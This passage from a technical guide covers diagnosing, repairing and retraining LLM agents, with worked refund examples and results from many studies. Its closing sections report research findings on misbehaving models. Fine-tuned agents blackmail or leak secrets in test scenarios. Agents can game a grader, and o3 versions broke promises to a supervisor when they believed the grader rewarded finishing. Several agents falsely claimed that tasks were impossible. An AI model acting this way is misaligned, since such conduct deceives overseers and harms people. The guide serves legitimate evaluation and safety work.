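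Limits have to cover the whole path that repeats. Suppose one agent writes an email to a customer and a second agent reviews it. A ten-turn limit on the writer won't stop the loop if each rejection restarts the count and the reviewer can reject the email any number of times. The developer needs to cap the number of rejections or give both agents a shared budget.

When a limit ends a run, the harness should record which limit it was, so that the tester can tell loops from slow but useful work. It should also pass the case and its last known state to a person, because the refund agent, for example, may have stopped after moving the money but before telling the customer.

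## Finding the cause of a failed run

A failing grade doesn't show the developer what to repair. *Failure attribution* means identifying the component and the step that caused a run to fail. A person can do this by reading the trajectory. Language models are much faster but often choose the wrong step.

### The procedure

1. Confirm that the test isn't at fault. The reference solution should pass, and no outage should have interrupted the run.
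2. Find where the failure became visible, such as a wrong payment, a missing email or a false closing message.
3. Trace the wrong value or decision back to the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run.
4. Name the type of failure, using a fixed list.
5. Do the same for other failed runs and count the types.

Suppose a customer reports that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and wants to return an unused toaster from order 4502. The shop refunds damaged goods in full but keeps a 15% fee on unwanted ones, so the correct refunds are $38 for the kettle and $34 for the toaster.

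| Step | What the agent does | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order 4417 | Kettle, $38, delivered six days ago |
| 2 | Reads the returns policy | Damaged goods: full refund. Unwanted goods: 15% fee |
| 3 | Writes "15% fee on all returns" and looks up order 4502 | Toaster, $40, delivered nine days ago |
| 4 | Checks order 4417 for an earlier refund | None |
| 5 | Checks order 4502 for an earlier refund | None |
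| 6 | Refunds $34 for the toaster | Pending |
| 7 | Checks the toaster refund | Complete |
| 8 | Works out a kettle refund of $32.30 and reads the approval policy | A person must approve refunds above $100 |
| 9 | Refunds $32.30 for the kettle | Pending |
| 10 | Emails the customer about both refunds | Sent |

The reference solution passes, so the test is probably sound. The failure first appears at step 9, where the agent pays $32.30 instead of $38. That amount comes from the calculation at step 8, which uses the fee from the note at step 3. The policy text at step 2 was correct, so the cause is the agent's misreading of it at step 3. The misreading did no harm at step 6 because the fee does apply to the toaster.

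The tester should also ask whether the agent could have done better at that point. The attribution method *DeFA* (2026) includes this check. If read_policy had returned an outdated page, the agent could not have known the right rule, and the developer should repair the tool instead.

To test the diagnosis, the tester restores the state before step 3, replaces the note with the correct rule and lets the agent continue. The tester also replays the original step for comparison. If 9 of 10 corrected replays succeed and only 2 of 10 unchanged ones do, the misreading very probably caused the failure.

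### Two definitions of the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the *decisive error*, the mistake whose correction changes the result. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the trajectory that follows when somebody corrects the action at step t. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

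Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return:

t* = the earliest step t after which every possible continuation fails.

The two definitions identify different steps in the refund run. Step 3 is the decisive error, because applying the right rule there would have led to the right payment. But the agent could still have avoided the failure by rereading the policy at step 8. Failure became inevitable only at step 9, because issue_refund rejects a second refund for the same order, so the agent can't pay the missing $5.70.

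They can also identify different components as the cause. Suppose a second agent must check every amount before payment, and it approves the $32.30. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to that approval, because an error remains recoverable as long as another component is responsible for catching it. The decisive error would still be the misreading. Both findings are useful to a developer, who could, for example, reword the policy and improve the check.

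### Why several steps can qualify

Correcting any one of the note at step 3, the calculation at step 8, or the amount at step 9 would make the refund run succeed, so treating the earliest error as the cause is a convention.

People also disagree about what an agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert may expect an agent to start with a web search, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code. The paper therefore ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. Language models disagree too. For *ReCast* (2026), three models labeled 1,496 failures, and all three agreed on the step in only 766. People had to settle 384 cases.

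The first mistake in a failed run is often not the cause of the failure. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) looked for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, and found at least one in 54% of 258 successful runs and 75% of 1,570 failed ones. The agent corrected the error in 20% of cases and found another route in 14%. In 18%, the error stayed uncorrected and later steps built on it. Most of the rest were minor, such as a pointless retry. A model labeled the errors and missed some that human checkers found, so the true share of runs with such errors may be higher.

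### Replay needs a comparison

An agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything. Huang and colleagues replayed 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven combinations of system and benchmark, with and without a correction. Between 1% and 42% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed without one.

| System and tasks | Rescued with no change | Rescued with a correction |
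|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1% | 47% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42% | 49% |
| Magentic-One, web research | 3% | 8% |

Corrections were followed by success in 49% of the failed MathChat runs, but this figure greatly overstates their effect because replay alone can turn a failure into a success. Replay can also make a successful run fail. When the researchers replayed successful Magentic-One runs unchanged, only 37% succeeded again.

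Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this effect from the score of a diagnosis:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after repeating the original action.

Canale and Soulis replayed each version five times, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single run. If a correction has no effect and both versions succeed half the time, about one comparison in six will show a gain of 40 points or more. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) likewise notes that one pair of replays is a noisy measurement, but the average over many pairs gives the true effect. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures from which the agent seldom recovered by itself.

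One test uses 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads the whole trajectory of a failed run, chooses one step and writes a replacement action for it, and the original agent continues from there. Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at 51 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, at 32. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two models. The Claude models did not run at their highest reasoning setting. There were five failures that no model could repair.

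In one run, the agent handled compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models' diagnoses show how differently the same failure can look:

| Diagnosis | Models | Successes after the change | Successes with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
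| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The run could be saved at two different steps, while the new refund amount apparently made things worse. The last column shows how noisy five replays are, because with no correction the agent succeeded three times from step 42 and only once from step 43.

### The MAST list of failure types

Once the tester knows where a run went wrong, a fixed list of failure types lets them compare that run with others. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 trajectories from five multi-agent systems, with trajectories averaging more than 15,000 lines. They started without a list, noted the problems they saw, and compared and grouped them until further reading produced no new types. This took each expert more than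 20 hours.

Three of the experts then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they labeled five trajectories independently, discussed their disagreements, and added, merged or reworded types. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.88 in the final rounds and 0.79 on two systems they had not used to develop the list. Both values are high, but the first comes from a small number of trajectories, and the experts had just spent hours agreeing on the definitions.

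The final list has 14 types, called modes, in three categories:

| Category | Mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognize that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents | Acts differently from its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
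| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Makes an assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The shares come from 1,642 trajectories of seven systems. They add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all labels, not of runs.

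Labeling that many trajectories by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labeled them using the definitions and some examples from the experts. On a test sample, it agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is the better guide because it corrects for chance agreement, which works out to about 74% here because most modes are absent from most runs. The model found 77% of the modes the experts had marked, and 83% of the modes it marked were right. Without the examples, its kappa was 0.58.

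A failure mode describes what happened, which may not be why the run failed. For example, agents also repeat steps in many successful runs. Missing information can have several explanations, as Cemri and colleagues point out. One agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the harness may have dropped it. The categories are partly a judgment about who should fix the problem, so repetition counts as a design issue even when a better model would avoid it.

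Testers may also need to add their own failure types. MAST has no failure mode for misreading a document, so testers would probably label the refund run as disobeying the task specification. A shop would learn more from a separate type called "misread a policy".

### How newer agents fail

The MAST trajectories come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports on agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. The agents used two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and the much larger GLM-5.2. GPT-5 labeled a sample of their failed runs, using a list of failure modes similar to MAST's. For all three models, the most frequent modes included repeating steps, disobeying the task specification and weak verification, in which the agent checks its work but not the properties that matter. The small models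 showed each of these problems more often than GLM-5.2, but all three models were about equally likely to continue after they should have stopped.

Repetition and disobeyed instructions therefore still occur in models newer than those studied in MAST. But a run could have several labels, and the judge read only failed runs, so the study can't show which of these failure modes caused the failures.

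For business tasks such as refunds, Li and colleagues gave every failed run a single main type:

| Type | Average share of failures |
|---|---|
| Doesn't recover from a tool error or failed lookup, or carries on as if it had worked | 79.9% |
| Changes the records, but incorrectly | 10.3% |
| Leaves the customer's request partly unresolved | 7.0% |
| Never makes the required change | 2.9% |

The $32.30 refund would belong in the second row. The large first group is too broad to guide a repair, because a developer would still need to know which tool failed and what the agent did next.

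Other tasks produce different failures. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 6,028 failed runs of leading models on 45 benchmarks. The most common problems were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests. The labels are less certain than in MAST. Two people agreed with a kappa of 0.66, and the model that labeled most of the runs agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.51. Since the tasks and categories differ so much between studies, the published share of failures in each category is a poor guide to what is wrong with a particular agent.

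### Early attempts to automate attribution

Zhang and colleagues created the Who&When benchmark in 2025 to test whether a model could replace the person who reads the trajectory. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

The researchers tried three methods with GPT-4o:

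- *All at once*: the model reads the complete record and names the agent and the step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a decisive mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step remains.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
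| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

These are averages over two groups of systems, with and without access to the task's correct answer. When the model read everything at once, it was better at identifying the agent but worse than random choice at identifying the exact step. On the longest runs, with about 90 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

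Although the three methods were often wrong about individual runs, they all correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the 58 runs of the Magentic-One system. A developer who only wants to know which component to work on first may not need an exact diagnosis of every failure.

### Attribution methods in 2026

The Who&When records contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. In the refund run, a tester with such a record would see the note about the 15% fee but not the policy text, so they couldn't tell whether the agent or the tool was wrong. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to diagnose reliably.

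The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs with full records, including prompts, tool results and the system's code. The best method without replay, an agent that searches the record, identified the component that caused the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step that caused it in 30.3%. With only the agents' output, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Replaying the suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%, or only about seven more runs. Saving complete records therefore helped much more than replay did. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third.

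*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure similar to the one for the refund run. A model finds the step where the failure became visible and traces which earlier steps supplied the information. It then works forward through those steps, noting where an error began, spread or disappeared, and searches separately for unresolved loops. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which correction would have prevented the failure, without replaying the run. In one group of Who&When runs, removing the loop search lowered step accuracy from 50% to 33%.

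In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a specialized model instead. It represents the run as a chain of steps and combines each step with the steps before and after it and with the responsible agent's behavior elsewhere. The earlier steps help show whether an action was wrong, and the later steps show what damage it did.

| Method | Test | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
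| Search through full record | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Same, with replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Error propagation | Who&When, Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Error propagation | Who&When, generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The TraceElephant methods were given the correct answer to the task, while error propagation was not. ASCon's test set, TracerTraj, was labeled automatically, and some of its failures come from deliberately inserted faults, which may be easier to recognize than natural ones. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 32.7% of cases on TracerTraj. On the Magentic-One runs, error propagation beat the previous best method by 3.4 percentage points, or two runs out of 58.

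Measuring accuracy against one label can also underrate or overrate a model. It underrates the model when several steps could count as the cause. Models matched the experts' judgments much better when In and colleagues sampled several answers and compared them with all the experts' labels. A single label can overrate the model when the labels follow a simple pattern. According to Canale and Soulis, Naagarajan and Streif found that a program that always names the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. Always choosing the last step fails when the score depends on saving the run. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its causal repair score fell from 45 points to 28.

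For now, developers should treat a model's answer as a list of steps that may have caused the failure. They can read those steps first and replay the important cases with a comparison.

### Reading trajectories systematically

Some problems become clear only when a tester reads many trajectories from the same evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a review of 6,390 trajectories from agents based on nine models, which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. The pass rates had hidden several kinds of failure:

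- One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%.
- Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of their messages stating, in effect, that the task was impossible with the information provided.
- Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call every time.

These failures don't necessarily show that a model lacks the skill. If an agent refuses in 10% of its runs and passes 45% overall, it passes half of the runs in which it doesn't refuse. An agent that ignores the required format may need a different harness. The Institute also uses such reviews to find bugs in its tests.

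A developer with hundreds of failed runs can start by reading a random sample of 30, which has a 96% chance of including a given problem that affects a tenth of the failures. Two people can then agree on a list of problem types, as the MAST experts did, and have a model label the remaining runs while they check a sample of its labels. The developer should also label some successful runs, because a problem that is just as common in those runs probably isn't causing the failures.

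Suppose the review of 40 failed refund runs gives these counts:

| Type | Runs |
|---|---|
| Misread a policy | 14 |
| Gave up after a tool error | 11 |
| Sent a wrong email or none | 9 |
| Faulty test | 4 |
| Paid the wrong customer | 2 |

The four faulty tests don't count against the agent. The difference between 14 and 11 is too small to establish which problem is more common. The two payments to the wrong customer should probably be dealt with first because they do the most harm.

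## Repairing and retraining the agent

A developer can repair an agent by correcting a tool or the harness, by changing the instructions or the history that the model sees, or by training the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). The diagnosis should decide which. Suppose the trajectories of the 40 failed refund runs show these causes:

| Failure | Runs | Cause | Repair |
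|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a policy | 14 | The page lists fees far from the goods they apply to | Rewrite the page |
| Gave up after a tool error | 11 | The error message says only "failed" | Make the tool state whether a retry is safe |
| Sent a wrong email or none | 9 | The summary of the history drops the amount paid | Keep payment results word for word |
| Faulty test | 4 | The agent was right | Correct the test and leave the agent alone |
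| Paid the wrong customer | 2 | The agent mistyped the order number | Make issue_refund reject other customers' orders |

None of these repairs touches the model. Training becomes worth considering if the agent still misreads policies after the developer has made them clear. The options also differ in cost, speed and risk (the speeds are rough estimates):

| What changes | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
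|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or harness | Developer time, new test runs | Hours or days | Shared code breaks tasks that used to work |
| Instructions or kept history | A short edit, new test runs | Minutes or hours | The model ignores the new text or applies it in the wrong cases |
| Weights | Training data, computing time, a new test of the whole agent | Days or weeks | Behavior changes in unrelated situations |

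A developer can reverse a single code edit, but undoing a bad effect of training means returning to the old weights and losing the other effects too. Companies that use a model through its provider often can't change its weights.

### How much a harness repair can achieve

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a program that uses language models to diagnose failed runs and repair the harness. It merges similar diagnoses, because a single failure may be an accident. It then chooses from a fixed list of repairs, such as checking arguments or limiting retries, and writes a change restricted to certain files. It tests the change on separate validation tasks and accepts it only if the targeted failure becomes rarer and the agent still solves nearly all the tasks it solved before.

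In one failed run, an agent had to request a payment but left out a required email address. The payment app returned an error, but the harness recorded the step as a success, and the agent declared the task complete. The repair has to make the error visible and require evidence of a new payment request before the agent can finish.

The researchers compared HarnessFix with other automatic methods on GAIA, SWE-Bench Verified (software repair), AppWorld (simulated everyday apps) and Terminal-Bench. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs.

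| Method | What it changes | GAIA | SWE-Bench | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| GEPA | Instructions | 46.7% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 19.6% |
| SCOPE | Instructions | 45.0% | 48.3% | 38.9% | 20.6% |
| Meta-Harness | Harness code | 56.7% | 54.7% | 40.4% | 23.5% |
| HarnessFix | Any part of the harness | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |

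Some of these gains amount to only a few tasks. On the 34 Terminal-Bench test tasks, HarnessFix gained three and beat Meta-Harness by one. GEPA and SCOPE gained little by changing instructions, but they used roughly half as many tokens as HarnessFix and search for improvements differently, so the table can't show that instructions matter less than code.

The harness still matters after an agent is trained. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) trained a coding model on rewards collected in several harnesses. The gains over plain imitation training were modest, and the choice of harness affected the results much more.

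### Turning trajectories into training data

Developers use trajectories for training in four main ways:

- *Imitation*, also called supervised fine-tuning, uses successful runs. Each step becomes an example of what to write in a given context. This is simple, but it copies any mistakes in runs that succeeded anyway, and it ignores the failed runs.
- *Preference pairs* combine one context with two possible actions, one marked as better. Both actions can come from a failed run.
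- *Reinforcement learning from outcomes* has the model attempt tasks, grades each run, and makes the actions in better runs more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning from single steps* gives each action its own reward, for example for choosing the right tool.

Outcomes are the easiest of these signals to collect, because the test already has a grader. But one reward at the end of a long run contains little information about which step was wrong. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why. The model attempts the same task G times, and each run gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average:

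Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G.

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the refund agent attempts the kettle and toaster task eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25, so successful runs get an advantage of +0.75 and failed ones get −0.25. In the run where the agent refunded $32.30 instead of $38, it misread the policy at step 3 but refunded the toaster correctly at step 6. Both steps get −0.25. *VICT* (2026) notes that training methods often give every action in a run the same advantage.

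Over many runs, correct steps should appear more often in the successful ones, so the errors partly average out. Longer tasks require more runs because the signal per step becomes sparser and noisier, as *The Horizon Gap* explains. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The group average is also a poor standard for later steps. It reflects the chance of success at the start of the task, but *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this chance can change a great deal during a run. Once the agent has paid the wrong amount, the run fails even if the email is perfect, so the email always gets a negative advantage.

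Several methods try to assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO, as described in *VICT*, compares actions taken from the same state in different runs. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model cites the most important steps when it summarizes its history, and training compares the cited steps of successful and failed runs. Step-level comparisons are finer but noisier than comparisons of whole runs, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two in proportions that vary by step.

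### DeLoop: training on the agent's own repetitions

For repeated calls, nobody has to work out which step was wrong, because a program can find them in the trajectory. DeLoop, the training method that Chen and colleagues developed in their study of loops, turns them into preference pairs:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and flag every call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same observation.
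2. Take the flagged call as the rejected action, y⁻.
3. Find the first later action in the same run that is a different call and isn't itself a repeat. This is the preferred action, y⁺.
4. Save both actions with x, the history as the model saw it just before the repeat.

If the agent never breaks out of the loop, the method produces no pair. It needs no grader. Of the 8,000 pairs in the main experiment, 83% came from runs that failed.

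Here is an invented run of the refund agent:

| Step | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_order, 4417 | Kettle, $38, delivered six days ago |
| 2 | read_policy, damaged goods | Full refund within 30 days |
| 3 | find_order, 4417 | Kettle, $38, delivered six days ago |
| 4 | read_policy, damaged goods | Full refund within 30 days |
| 5 | issue_refund, 4417, $38 | Pending |

Step 3 is a repeat, and so is step 4, which means that the first acceptable alternative is step 5. The pair is:

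- x: the instructions, the customer's request, and steps 1 and 2
- y⁻: find_order, 4417
- y⁺: issue_refund, 4417, $38

This is a good lesson, because the agent already had everything it needed after step 2. But the rule doesn't check whether the preferred action is right, so if the agent had refunded $83 at step 5, that call would have become the preferred action. The rule would also mark a legitimate second check of a pending payment as a rejected action if the status hadn't changed. A developer should therefore exclude such checks and read a sample of the pairs before training.

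#### The loss

DeLoop trains on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make this loss smaller:

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes action y after history x, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model.
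- β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a departure from the original model. Chen and colleagues used 0.05.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5) = 0.69. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

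The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it can fall even when the preferred action becomes less likely, as long as the rejected action's log-probability falls further. In the experiment, the average log-probability of the preferred actions fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeated calls fell from −40.6 to −132.6, so the training mainly taught the model to avoid repeating calls. For a pair with these values, the number inside σ is 0.05 × (−7.1 + 92.0) = 4.25, and the loss is only 0.014.

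#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 300 new tasks, using a harness that summarized long histories. The second column counts runs in which the harness executed at least one repeated call.

| Method | Runs with a loop | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Repetition penalty | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 | 14,700 |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
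| Imitation of successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 | 25,200 |
| GRPO with a penalty for each repeat | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 | 13,400 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |
| DeLoop with duplicate blocker | 1.3% | 27.7% | 4.8 | 12,800 |

DeLoop and the duplicate blocker stopped about the same number of loops, but only DeLoop made the runs shorter. The higher success rate with the repetition penalty comes from a single run of the 300 tasks, so it may be due to chance.

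The contrast within each pair seems essential. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, 37.7% of runs still looped. In a separate test on 128 tasks, brief training on pairs of random actions from the same trajectories lowered the loop rate only from 66.1% to 54.8%. When training on random pairs used as many weight updates as DeLoop, the loop rate was 69.5%, compared with 5.5% for DeLoop's own pairs.

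Larger models also solved more tasks after training:

| Model | Loops before | Loops after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

Without summaries, the untrained 14B and 32B models had solved 54.0% and 46.7% of the tasks. DeLoop therefore recovered most of the performance these models had lost because of the summaries. The training didn't noticeably damage Qwen3-8B's other abilities. The model solved 52 of 182 programming problems after training, compared with 53 before, and followed written instructions about as well.

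#### Why fewer loops need not mean more solved tasks

An agent may repeat a call because it doesn't know what to do next, and training it not to repeat the call doesn't teach it what to do instead. Chen and colleagues examined 250 points at which the untrained Qwen3-8B had looped and recorded the model's next action. DeLoop lowered the share of actions that were repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the share that matched the recorded way out of the loop stayed at about 20%. The share that ended the task with an answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%.

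The trained agent often stopped earlier. On the 164 tasks where it answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% in 2.7 steps. The untrained agent solved the same share but took 13.0 steps, so its extra steps cost money without solving more tasks.

An agent can also avoid loops by doing almost nothing. Suppose each call it makes after a summary has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, given what the agent can see. If it averages at most ε repeats per task, it can average at most ε/δ such calls. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 1, that is four calls. In one version of DeLoop with a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each update), only 0.7% of runs looped, but the agent took 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%. Developers therefore should not choose between trained models by loop rate alone.

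### Training for large tool sets

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to choose among hundreds of tools. Two studies from 2026 tried this with Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run cheaply.

Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, trained it on 304 tasks that use 28 MCP servers. The agent first sees only a list of servers and loads the tools of one server at a time. Since these tasks have no single correct answer, GPT-5 wrote a rubric of twelve weighted criteria for each task. A judge model gives criterion i a score dᵢ between 0 and 1, and each category of criteria gets the weighted average

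S = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The reward is a weighted sum of scores in four categories: completing the task, choosing suitable tools, using their results faithfully and passing the right arguments. If the refund agent pays the right amount (weight 10, score 1) but leaves it out of the email (weight 5, score 0), it scores 10/15 = 0.67 in the category that contains both checks. This is more informative than a pass or fail, but every action in the run still receives the same reward.

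The table shows how well the agents completed their tasks, on a scale from 0 to 10. A different model, o4-mini, graded the test.

| Agent | Familiar servers | Test with 11 new servers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's overall score | 3.25 | 3.64 |
| Trained on rubric, GPT-4o as judge | 3.43 | 3.91 |
| Trained on rubric, Qwen3-30B as judge | 3.87 | 4.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, a far larger model | 4.38 | 4.36 |

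The gain carried over to tasks with new servers, which suggests that the model learned more than the details of particular tools. But its score for using tool results faithfully fell from 4.49 to 4.01 on the familiar servers, even though faithfulness was part of the reward. Both tests contain only tool tasks, so they can't show whether other abilities declined.

The study also shows that training can change which harness works best, so developers shouldn't rely on a comparison made before training. Loading single tools on demand, instead of all of a server's tools, lowered the untrained model's score from 2.73 to 2.36. After training with the same judge and no rubric, the agent that loaded single tools scored 3.48, compared with 3.12 for the agent that loaded all of a server's tools.

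*MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 8,000 examples with 70 servers and 527 tools. It used separate rewards for reasoning and tool calls, each applied only to the corresponding part of the model's text. The tool reward checks the server, the tool and the arguments against a reference. When the two rewards would push the weights in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each update.

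After training, the agent completed 25 of 95 everyday tasks (26.32%), up from 15 (15.79%). Half the gain came from the 12 travel tasks, where it went from one success to six. The training and the test used the same 70 servers. On MCP-Atlas, which has different servers, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 4.0%, which is still very low.

On GAIA, the score rose from 13.2% to 15.1% on the easiest questions but fell from 10.5% to 7.0% on the harder Level 2, though the paper's summary describes the gains on these outside tests as "monotone". The Level 2 percentages would fit a fall from nine correct answers to six out of 86, which could be due to chance, as could the gain on the easiest questions. Du and colleagues ran each test only once because live servers make the runs expensive. Training took about 36 hours on eight GPUs, with roughly 131,000 practice runs, and the agent spent most of that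 time waiting for tools.

### What training can damage

Training can change behavior that nobody meant to change. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on recorded tool use and then put it in invented situations where it could leak secrets or blackmail somebody to reach a goal. A model trained only on harmless runs leaked secrets or resorted to blackmail in 15.5% of cases, substantially more often than the original model. Removing harmful actions from a different training set hardly helped. However, the same models showed no scheming in other tests. A developer who trains the refund agent on successful refunds should still repeat the safety tests afterwards.

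Training on a test's own grader can also teach the agent to satisfy the grader without doing what the developer wants. The kettle grader checks that the agent called read_policy before issue_refund, but not which page it read. An agent trained on this grader could learn to open any page, ignore it and issue the refund, and still get a perfect score. The reasoning reward in *MCPDisCo* has a similar weakness, because it counts words from the user's request and measures whether neighboring sentences are similar, but doesn't check the logic.

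In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training can make a model follow its grader more generally. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in behavior between the copies shows how much the model follows what it believes the grader rewards.

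In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
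| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed honesty would earn the reward. The researchers saw a similar upward trend on coding tasks, though its strength varied. All these versions came from a single run without safety training, so the figures don't show how the released o3 behaves. They do show that a high score can become less informative as training continues. This is because a model that follows its grader can behave the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

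### Keeping tasks and graders out of training

The developer should divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets before starting any repair. Training tasks supply the failures and the training data, validation tasks help the developer choose between repairs, and test tasks measure the final result. HarnessFix used 60 training, 30 validation and 60 test tasks for GAIA. If the developer changes the agent because of a failure on a test task, they should move that task to the training set and replace it with a new test task.

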